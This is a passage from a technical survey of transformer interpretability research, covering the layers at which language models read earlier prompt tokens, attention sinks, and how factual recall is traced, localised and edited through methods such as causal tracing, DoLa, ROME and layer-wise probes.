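The models answered 194 questions about capitals, added and subtracted two or three single-digit numbers, answered 1,000 questions from SQuAD (where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph), and summarized 100 news articles. The table shows the layer from which each model did about as well as it did without interference.

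| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama2, Mistral, Yi | about 50% depth | about 70% depth |
| Arithmetic | Llemma | layer 16 (50%) | about 90% depth |
| SQuAD | Llama2 | layer 20 (63%) | layers 25–27 (78–84%) |
| SQuAD | Yi | layer 25 (78%) | never |
| SQuAD | Mistral | layer 30 (94%) | never |
| News summaries | Llama2 | layer 20 (63%) | never |
| News summaries | Yi | top layers | top layers |
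| News summaries | Mistral | close, but never equal | never |

On the capitals, accuracy often stayed near chance up to a critical layer and then rose steeply. That layer ranged from 8 (Llama2 with freezing) to 25 (Yi with shuffled states). Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a model first gathers information from previous tokens and then processes it internally.

The two columns show that, for capitals, the earlier tokens need no updating after about layer 16, but the answer position still needs their content until about layer 22. Its last essential reading of those tokens therefore happens between those layers, at the upper end of the middle third. The swap points to a similar depth. All three models answered "Paris" when the swap came early and "Rome" when it came in about the top third.

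Noise can make a model seem to use information from earlier tokens until a later layer than it does, because random vectors are unlike anything the later layers normally receive. When the model fails, it may lack the content, or the noise may have disrupted its processing. Success is easier to interpret, and it came at much later layers or not at all when the model had to find a phrase in a paragraph, as in SQuAD. That task requires moving the answer itself from the prompt, while naming a capital requires very little from the prompt because the model has already learned the fact.

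Skipping attention had much the same effect as shuffled states on capitals, SQuAD and summaries. In arithmetic, it reduced Llemma to chance regardless of the layer where skipping began. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention up to the last layer because every token matters in a sum. But noise in the top 10% of layers did Llemma little harm, so missing information from earlier tokens cannot fully explain the result. Each position also attends to itself, and skipping attention removes that contribution too.

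### How much each layer matters to later tokens

Freezing switches off all updates above layer $k$ at once. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, instead skipped a single layer $s$ and measured how much each later layer changed its output. Let $c_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} - h_{\ell-1,t}$ be what layer $\ell$ adds at position $t$ in a normal run, and $\bar c_{\ell,t}$ what it adds when the model skips layer $s$. The effect of $s$ on $\ell$ is

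$$E(s,\ell) = \max_t \frac{\lVert c_{\ell,t} - \bar c_{\ell,t}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\ell,t}\rVert}$$

with the maximum also taken over prompts. To isolate the flow between tokens, they picked a position in the text, skipped layer $s$ only up to that position, and took the maximum only over the positions after it. Any effect must then have travelled through attention.

In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten word problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, layers in the first half strongly affected later tokens. Layers in the second half had barely any effect on them, except for a few at the very top. But when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers at every position, skipping late layers affected the predictions about as much as skipping early ones. The late layers seem to refine the prediction at their own position without producing much that later positions use.

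Several other measurements change at the same depth. Each layer's output, especially from attention, becomes small compared with the residual stream. Layers in the later part of the first half mostly oppose what is already in the stream and partly erase it, while layers in the second half reinforce it. The logit lens prediction also starts to approach the model's final prediction around this depth.

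Some decline towards the top is unavoidable, because a layer can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none. That does not explain a sharp drop at the halfway point. Ten problems is a small sample, but taking the maximum makes the result more convincing, since even one strong use of a late layer on one token would have shown up.

Csordás and colleagues also tested how long earlier tokens affect the answer, by replacing one token's state at one layer with an average state and measuring how much the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing tokens of a simple arithmetic question affected the answer until about the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards. In the noise test, Llemma's answers depended on earlier tokens until 90% depth. The different interventions, as well as the different models, may explain this gap. An average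 state is less disruptive than a random one, and when only one token's state is replaced, neighbouring tokens may still hold copies of its content.

The halfway point does not hold for every model. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the drop is present but weaker. In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, early layers hardly build on what earlier positions have computed. Integration across tokens seems to start around layer 40 (63% depth), about where it has mostly ended in Llama, and a single layer moves most of the information from earlier positions. A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), again found that Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes and versions trained for reasoning under-use their depth, but it relied on cosine similarity and the logit lens, which do not track the movement of information between tokens.

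### Attention sinks and the case for early mixing

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) puts most of the mixing much earlier. It divides the stack into broad mixing (0–20% depth), compression with little mixing (20–85%) and selective refinement (85–100%). If this is right, tokens exchange the least information in the middle third.

They base this on attention weights. In many heads, most of the weight falls on the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. They score it by the average weight it receives from all $T$ positions in head $h$ of layer $\ell$:

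$$\text{sink score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{first}}$$

A head counts as a sink head if its score is at least 0.3, and a layer's sink rate is the share of its heads that qualify. In most of the models tested, the sink rate jumps within the first few layers. The mixing score is the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a position spreads its attention over many others. The mixing score falls from above 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers.

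The sink exists because a head's attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place because its value vector, which is what the head copies, is close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.02, and 0.1 to "Italy", whose value vector has length 1. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.018, while "Italy" contributes one of length 0.1, which is more than five times as long even though "Italy" has a ninth of the weight.

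The first position has nothing before it to read, so if it always holds the same marker, its hidden state is the same for every prompt. A high attention weight on that marker therefore moves no information about the prompt. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) lists this distortion of attention patterns among the practical drawbacks of sinks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the sinks to massive activations, which are extremely large values that the feed-forward parts of certain layers add to the first token's state. When they removed the first layer's feed-forward output at that token in Llama 3 8B, the sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that sinks appear after massive activations begin. The claim that massive activations cause sinks is well supported, at least in some models.

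It is much less clear that integration stops when sinks appear. A head can qualify as a sink head with 70% of its weight on other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the strength of sinks in the middle layers depends on the prompt, so some heads that attend mostly to the sink on one text attend more to other tokens on another. As they acknowledge, the mixing score also does not distinguish between different kinds of sharp attention. A head that puts all its weight on the sink gets the same low score as one that puts all its weight on "Italy", even though the second head is moving the information the model needs. High entropy in the early layers shows that heads average over many tokens, but that average may contain little information about any one of them.

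The evidence for compression has a similar weakness. It measures how far one direction dominates the hidden states of all tokens in a text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the others align with the first. The dominant direction's share of the total is then at least

$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

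Suppose the first of ten tokens has a state of length 100 and the other nine have states of length 1, all at right angles to one another. One direction then accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length, so the measure indicates extreme compression even though the other nine tokens may have lost no information.

The freezing result contradicts the strongest version of the early account, in which the first 20% of layers are enough to integrate a prompt. If that were true, freezing the earlier tokens at layer 6 of 32 should do little harm, but it left accuracy on the capitals near chance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues allow for selective exchange near the top, and their evidence supports the narrower claim that *diffuse* attention occurs mostly in the early layers. Even this pattern may depend on the architecture. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026), an ordinary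 transformer followed the three phases, while models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly, had much weaker sinks and no clear compression phase.

### Freezing and hiding the prompt in newer models

Engineers trying to process long prompts with less compute have run newer tests. In *POP*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) in effect repeated the freezing experiment on more recent models, without retraining them. They ran all prompt tokens except the last through only the earlier layers, and the remaining layers used those tokens' frozen states. The last prompt token and all generated tokens went through every layer.

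Freezing at about two-thirds depth lowered average scores only slightly. Over eight text tasks, the average fell from 70.19 to 68.47 in Llama-3.1-8B. Over twelve tasks, some with images, it fell from 74.00 to 73.16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 63.07 to 62.95 in Gemma-3-12B. He, Fu and colleagues also varied the freezing depth in Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Prompt tokens frozen from | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
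| never | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 80% depth | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| 67% depth | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 60% depth | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% depth | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 40% depth | 38.5 | 5.5 |

Processing the prompt tokens is useful only up to around half depth for word problems and around 60% depth for questions over several documents. This agrees with the skipping results in Llama. It also supports *CogSteer*'s statement that late layers involve less token processing, as long as the statement refers to tokens that the model has already read. The last prompt token is an exception, since the HotpotQA score fell to 11.5 when its processing also stopped at two-thirds depth.

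He, Fu and colleagues then blocked the top third of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers from attending to any earlier prompt tokens. The GSM8K score fell to 2.1 and the HotpotQA score to 1.2. These drops suggest that the late layers still read the prompt heavily, but part of the effect may come from unwanted content that the cut itself introduces. The cut blocks the first token, which acts as an attention sink, so heads that would have attended to it must instead attend to tokens whose value vectors are not close to zero.

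*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems, but in a retrained model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that layers above a cutoff could see the generated tokens but not the prompt. With the cutoff at layer 24 of 32, the model averaged 49.1 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for a model with the usual access. Making the first token, which carries no information about the question, visible again in all layers raised the average to 51.2.

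Lower cutoffs reduced scores more, even with the first token visible. The average score was 49.9 with the cutoff at layer 20 and 45.4 at layer 16. This decline was concentrated in some tasks. On DROP, which tests reasoning over a passage, the score at layer 16 was 35.9, compared with 51.7 for full access, while scores on coding problems fell by only about four points.

These results show that a model can learn to finish reading the prompt by 75% depth, but not that the original Llama did so, because training may have moved the reading to lower layers. The upper layers could also still get prompt information indirectly, from generated tokens that had read the prompt in lower layers. When Oh and colleagues also blocked attention between generated tokens above layer 24, the average fell to 47.2.

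They also measured attention in the model with full access. To avoid the sink, they left out the first token, then rescaled the weights on the user's prompt to sum to one and used their entropy to measure how selective attention was. For reasoning and knowledge questions, the total weight on the prompt was highest at layer 1, but attention was most selective at layers 13 and 14. For mathematics it was most selective at layer 15. Coding was an exception, at layer 3. Oh and colleagues say these attention weights do not prove what the layers do. Still, they are the clearest sign of a peak in the middle third, and they suggest another interpretation of the low mixing scores there, which is that many heads may be inactive while others pick out particular tokens.

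### Copying a name in the second half

Selective reading can also come later. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied one of the simplest forms of integration, repeating a name from the prompt. The experiments used the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with 100 names in five templates such as "Q: einstein is my friend. who is my friend. A:".

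To find the layers that can do the copying, they let the answer position attend to the name only within a window of consecutive layers. They ran the prompt up to the start of the window and moved the name's hidden state into a run with a placeholder. At the end of the window, they moved the answer position's state into a fresh run that had only the placeholder. The later layers could then produce the name only from the information the answer position had received within the window.

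Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the model never succeeded. In the second half, success with the 8-layer windows peaked around layer 20 (56% depth), fell around layer 24 (67%) and rose again near the end. Consistent with this, blocking attention to the name eight layers at a time caused few or no failures in the first half, and the worst failures came just past the midpoint and at the end. Copying therefore still requires attention in the last third of the layers, so integration is not always over by two-thirds depth. This fits the SQuAD results, where Mistral and Yi never fully recovered from noise.

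The early layers contribute in a different way. In another experiment, He, Liu and colleagues let the answer position attend to the name at every layer but blocked the other words in the prompt from doing so. Almost half the time, the model then gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates it often failed to identify the person at all, because the answer position attended much less to the name in the late layers. Restoring that attention to its original level fixed nearly all of these failures.

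Letting the other words attend to the name in just two layers also helped a lot, and layers 5 and 6 worked best overall. So in this model, attention among the prompt words at about 15% depth helps determine what the answer position copies in layers past the midpoint and near the top.

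## Tracing the recall of a single fact

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to supply a word that is not in the prompt, whereas to repeat a name it only has to move something that is. This is called one-step recall because it takes a single lookup. In a two-hop question, the model first needs an intermediate fact that the question leaves out. In experiments on one-step recall, most of the lookup happens well before the late layers, although those layers help to select and express the answer. *CogSteer* instead associates factual knowledge with late layers.

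### From a name to a sport

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced prompts of this kind through Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers, which the team numbers from 0. It used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those to whose sport the model assigned a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with a worked example about golf, so that the model would answer with a sport. If "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each, recall takes four steps:

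1. *Assembling the name.* Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify the player. In layers 0 and 1, attention copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".
2. *Looking up attributes.* The feed-forward parts of layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that contains facts about the player, including his sport.
3. *Moving the relevant one.* A few attention heads, the most important of them in layer 16, copy the sport from "Jordan" to "of", the last position.
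4. *Turning it into output.* The vectors that these heads add at "of" raise the score for "basketball" directly when the model applies the unembedding.

To find out when the lookup finishes, the team built a classifier from the weights of the layer-16 head and the unembedding weights for the three sports. The classifier needed no training, so it could not have memorised which athlete plays what. Replacing the model's computation from layer 16 onwards with this classifier lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The team then applied the classifier to the name position at earlier layers. It was right about 90% of the time by layer 6, 22% of the way through the model, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8.

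Attention contributes little once the model has assembled the name. Replacing the output of every attention part from layer 2 onwards with its average hurt the lookup only slightly. With both simplifications, accuracy was still 85% at layer 6, and keeping more of the feed-forward parts raised it to 94%.

The model also retrieved the sport when the prompt contained only the athlete's name. In the Michael Jordan prompt, the lookup at the position of "Jordan" cannot depend on which fact the rest of the prompt calls for, because that position cannot use the words after it.

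The task is narrow, with three possible answers, and the filter used to select athletes is imperfect. The team points out that if the model had guessed the sport of a thousand unfamiliar athletes, about a third could have passed the filter by luck. Requiring a probability above 50% makes this less likely.

### Causal tracing

Earlier experiments had found signs of the lookup in a much wider range of facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt:

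- In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
- In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("Michael Jordan"), with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The model usually loses the answer.
- In the *restored run*, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one position and one layer. The remaining layers then run as usual.

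Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}_{\ell,t} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_{\ell,t}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise, and 0.50 when the researchers restore the state at "Jordan" after layer 10. The total effect is 0.70, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.40.

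Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the top layers at the last token of the prompt were also important, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position.

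Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Researchers usually restore such components across a window of neighbouring layers, such as five or ten, so the results indicate a range rather than an exact layer. Meng and colleagues call the range "middle layers", but layer 15 of 48 is on the border between the early and middle thirds.

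A large indirect effect does not show that the model has already looked up the fact, because later layers could still do so. Meng and colleagues therefore restored a state while holding the feed-forward parts above it, at the same position, to their output from the corrupted run. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. They saw no such transition when they did the same with attention. This is better evidence of where the computation takes place, because it shows that the answer depends on the feed-forward parts between those lower and higher layers.

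### Cutting attention to the subject

Causal tracing finds the states that contain enough information to produce the answer, but it doesn't show in which layers that information moves to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) looked for these layers by blocking connections between positions. It set the match scores between two positions to minus infinity, so that the softmax gave the connection a weight of zero. The experiments used prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for the 28-layer GPT-J. Each block covered nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, to reduce the chance that the information would move in a layer just before or after.

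Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation ("plays the sport of"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. This second drop came at earlier layers, even in prompts that put the subject and the relation in a different order. So the last position first receives information about the relation and then receives the answer from the subject.

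Geva and colleagues also examined what the subject's position contains by the time the last position reads from it. They applied the logit lens to the subject's position and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of related tokens approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the averaged embeddings of the tokens in the subject's name. Setting ten consecutive early feed-forward parts of GPT-2 XL to zero reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

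The last step is to select one attribute out of many. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention part at the last position had an output whose top token, when read through the unembedding, was the final answer. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so attention did more than copy the top token from there. This extraction also depended on the earlier lookup, becoming up to 50% less frequent when Geva and colleagues gave the upper attention parts an early version of the subject's hidden states.

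These upper layers also store some of the knowledge. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head directly map a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings are spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, in the second half of the model. The estimate is approximate because the weights were applied to token embeddings rather than the hidden states that the heads receive. It is still the best evidence in these experiments that late layers store facts.

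Completing a memorised phrase is simpler than recalling a fact. An idiom usually has one correct ending, so the model does not have to look up many attributes of a subject and choose among them. Geva and colleagues cite Haviv and colleagues (2023), who found in experiments on idioms that early feed-forward parts are crucial for memorised predictions too. The two kinds of recall therefore seem to share an early lookup. Facts in GPT-2 XL also need a second stage, in which upper attention layers select the attribute. Idioms probably depend less on that stage, but testing this would require making the same cuts for both kinds of recall in one model.

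### Other models and later tests

These experiments used models that are now several years old. The general order has held up well, but the roles of the attention and feed-forward parts vary more than the early papers suggested.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward parts again had large effects at the last token of the subject. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the largest effects came from attention in the earliest layers, concentrated in the fourth. But freezing those attention parts in their corrupted state made little difference, which Choe and colleagues attributed to a weakness of the method. They then set attention output to zero in five consecutive layers at a time, which confirmed that early attention mattered.

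They conclude that Qwen models store facts in early attention. Another explanation is that early attention assembles the name, as it does in Pythia, and that the method detects this step. With noise on both "Michael" and "Jordan", restoring the output of early attention at "Jordan" may bring back the information about "Michael" that the lookup needs.

Two such steps can combine in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring layer-0 attention alone had an effect of 0.24, restoring the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 8 alone had an effect of 0.78, and restoring both had an effect of 0.94. No single feed-forward part had an effect much above 0.03. Causal tracing also showed a second peak at the subject in layers 18 to 25, but further analysis indicated that these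 layers pass on what the early ones retrieved, so a late causal peak does not always mean that the model retrieves the fact late.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites, early layers at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the last position, in every other language model tested. Models that combined one of these with an image encoder had only the second site. In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that attention in layer 9, counting from 0, responds mainly to the subject. Swapping its output between two prompts had one-fifth the effect when the prompts shared a subject, while sharing a relation made little difference. The feed-forward part of layer 0 was already sensitive to the relation at the end of the prompt, which agrees with the order Geva and colleagues found.

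One measurement in a newer model seems to suggest a later lookup. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) used the unembedding to read what the feed-forward parts of Llama-3.1-8B add at the subject's position. These additions favoured the subject's own attributes over those of other subjects. The preference was strongest in the final layer, about six to eight times stronger than at layer 30 of 32, the next highest. But the unembedding only detects attributes in the format of the output vocabulary. In Pythia, a classifier based on an attention head could read the sport at layer 6, long before the model had to express it as a word. The late peak in Llama may reflect the format of the vectors more than the layer where the lookup happens.

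### Names and dates that change near the top

*DoLa* (2023), which introduced a method for generating text, is a common source for the idea that late layers supply facts. In it, Chuang, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 32-layer LLaMA-7B and compared each layer's prediction with the final one. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, the higher layers' predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" still differed greatly from the final ones. Predictions for words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, hardly changed after the middle layers.

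A larger test used 3,250 sentences with labelled names. For each token, Chuang and colleagues found the even-numbered layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's. When the next token was part of a name, that layer was between 22 and 30 in 58% of cases. For other tokens, it was in that range in 22% of cases and was usually layer 0, the word embeddings.

DoLa uses such differences to change the output. Let $q_j(x)$ be the probability of token $x$ according to layer $j$, and $q_N(x)$ its probability according to the last layer. At each step, the method selects from a set of candidate layers $\mathcal{J}$ the one that differs most from the last, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard distance between probability distributions:

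$$M = \underset{j\in\mathcal{J}}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

It then scores every token by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases}\log\dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge 0.1\,\max_w q_N(w)\\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. The cut-off in the first line prevents a very unlikely token from getting a high score just because its probability rose slightly from near zero.

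In an example from the paper, the right answer is Olympia, but Seattle is plausible at every layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Seattle's probability rises from 0.40 at layer $M$ to 0.45 at the final layer, while Olympia's rises from 0.05 to 0.35. The model would normally answer Seattle. DoLa uses the ratio of the final probability to the one at layer $M$, which is 1.125 for Seattle and 7 for Olympia. If no other token passes the cut-off, DoLa gives Olympia a probability of 86%.

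On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models. The best candidate layers for this benchmark were in the upper part of each model. But on the multiple-choice version, contrasting with the word embeddings alone worked nearly as well. The table gives a score based on the probability the model assigns to true answers.

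| Model | Normal output | Contrast with word embeddings | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 | 63.6 | 64.6 |

About nine-tenths of the gain remains when the comparison is with layer 0, before any layer has run. This comparison captures everything that all the layers add, so we can't use it to tell whether the facts come from late layers. Part of the gain also depends on how Chuang and colleagues calculate the score. They left out the final softmax for this test, and LLaMA-7B's score drops from 63.8 to 52.2 when it is included.

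On FACTOR, which tests factual accuracy in longer passages, and on two reasoning benchmarks, the best candidate layers were in the lower part of the model. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the many tokens in longer texts that do not express key facts. In GPT-2 Medium, DoLa lowered the FACTOR score for news from 41.0 to 22.2, and later tests found little or no gain in many other models. As a measurement, DoLa shows that LLaMA's predictions for names and dates often remain unsettled until close to the top, but it does not show that the model looks up the answer there.

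### Atomic numbers, and the difference between lookup and expression

An experiment on the periodic table separates the two more clearly. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama models prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is". They trained probes at every layer to predict properties of 50 elements from the hidden state at the last position. The probes did well from the intermediate layers onwards. In Llama 3 8B, however, the token "12" appeared among the logit lens's 50 most likely tokens only in much later layers, after simple tokens such as "and".

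The wording of the prompt also affected the late layers. When Lei and Cooper asked a full question, the next token was typically a word like "The" instead of the value, and probes on the later layers became worse at predicting an element's group (its column in the periodic table). When the prompt asked only for the atomic number, probes could predict the group as well as when the prompt asked for the group itself up to the intermediate layers, but their performance dropped sharply in later layers. The late layers of these models seem to keep mainly the information needed to predict the next token.

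A probe may succeed by detecting the element's name, so Lei and Cooper also changed the hidden states. They used the states of the other elements to calculate a target element's state, assuming that the elements lie on a spiral defined by atomic number and group. They inserted this vector at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, at the last token of the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", which doesn't name an element. With the best spirals, more than 70% of the atomic numbers the model predicted were within two of the correct value. With shuffled atomic numbers, the method performed poorly. The model can therefore use a value in this format from 25% depth, well before the late layers convert it into a token.

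The two sets of results are compatible if the model looks up a fact and expresses it in separate steps. In the Michael Jordan prompt, the sport is available at "Jordan" by layer 6 of Pythia, but the main head that copies it to "of" is in layer 16. A logit lens at "of" would not show the sport before then, and might not show it until even later if later layers still had to convert it into the output format. DoLa's comparison uses only the last position and only the output format, so a late change could mean that the fact has just arrived, that it has just been converted, or that a competing answer such as "Seattle" has been suppressed. It could also mean that the model really does look up the fact late, for instance in the attention heads that map subjects to answers. Distinguishing these explanations requires intervening inside the model, which DoLa does not do.

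### Choosing a layer to edit

If feed-forward parts look up a fact in a certain range of layers, it seems natural to edit the fact there. Meng and colleagues did this with ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one layer. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward part, $W$, as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. The key $k_*$ is the average pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject. An optimiser then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, for example Paris as the location of the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

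$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the term with $C$ keeps the change for other keys small.

After the edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one for virtually all of the 7,500 test facts, and for 96.4% of the rephrased prompts. Edits made at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts, and this layer is near the peak in the causal tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that facts are stored in the layers around that peak.

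Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the agreement between tracing and editing holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. ROME normally edits layer 6, but tracing located many facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

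On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7% may therefore come from the poor results at the last layer, and scores at the other layers were so close to perfect that there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they measured success on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a different set of facts.

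They also tried four editing methods on tasks that resemble causal tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the task was to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same problem as causal tracing. Even then, choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

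Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where hidden states contain a fact, but they treat where a change to the weights will override that fact as a separate question. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well.

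The design of ROME may explain part of the result. Its optimiser searches for a vector at the chosen layer that produces the new answer, and it can find one whether or not that layer contributed to the old answer. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers can use the new vector, so it is closer to a test of steering than of storage.

Later accounts emphasize the number of layers involved. The teaching notes in Bau Lab's *Factual Association* take the objection to mean that several layers and sets of weights take part in retrieving a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that, at the subject's tokens, different layers can do the same work and the layers involved need not be adjacent. If so, tracing may find a fact in one group of layers even when editing another group would change the answer just as well.

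## Training classifiers on the hidden states of each layer

Tracing and editing follow one fact at a time. With probes, researchers can survey many kinds of content at every depth, although a probe shows only where information is easy to read. They fit a separate classifier at each layer $\ell$:

$$p(y \mid h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $y$ is the label, such as "positive" or "negative", and training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Accuracy on unseen texts can then be plotted against depth. Atomic numbers, for example, were readable from the intermediate layers onwards. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models often estimated statistics from hidden states more accurately than the language model did in its text.

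Early probes of image networks became more accurate with every layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that those networks had learned a single task, so their last layer could well be the best one for it. In BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, probes instead read syntax most easily from the middle layers. Many researchers came to see the layers as a pipeline that runs from words through grammar to meaning, although the best depth for reading meaning varied between probes.

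### Knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks

If models handled facts and reasoning in separate layers, probes for the two should peak at different depths. To look for such differences, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted 24 benchmarks into 8 that mostly require recall and 16 that mostly require inference or calculation. They scored 16 models on these benchmarks, but the layer measures on all 24 cover only one model, and the probes cover three models on four benchmarks.

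For the layer measures, they gave Qwen2.5-7B each question and recorded two numbers per layer at the last token. Let $p_{\ell,j}$ be the attention that this token pays to token $j$, averaged over heads, and $h_{\ell,r}$ the $r$-th of the $d$ numbers in its hidden state. Attention entropy and sparsity are

$$H_\ell = -\sum_j p_{\ell,j}\log p_{\ell,j}, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{1}{d}\,\#\{\,r : |h_{\ell,r}| < 0.01\,\}$$

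Entropy again measures how widely attention spreads, and sparsity is the share of the hidden state that is close to zero. Sparsity in the lowest layers varied between benchmarks, but ranking them by sparsity did not clearly separate knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks. LogiQA, a logic benchmark, ranked near the top with TruthfulQA, mathematics ranked in the middle, and both kinds of task appeared at the bottom. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.19). The sparsity differences mostly reflected how the prompts ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.37).

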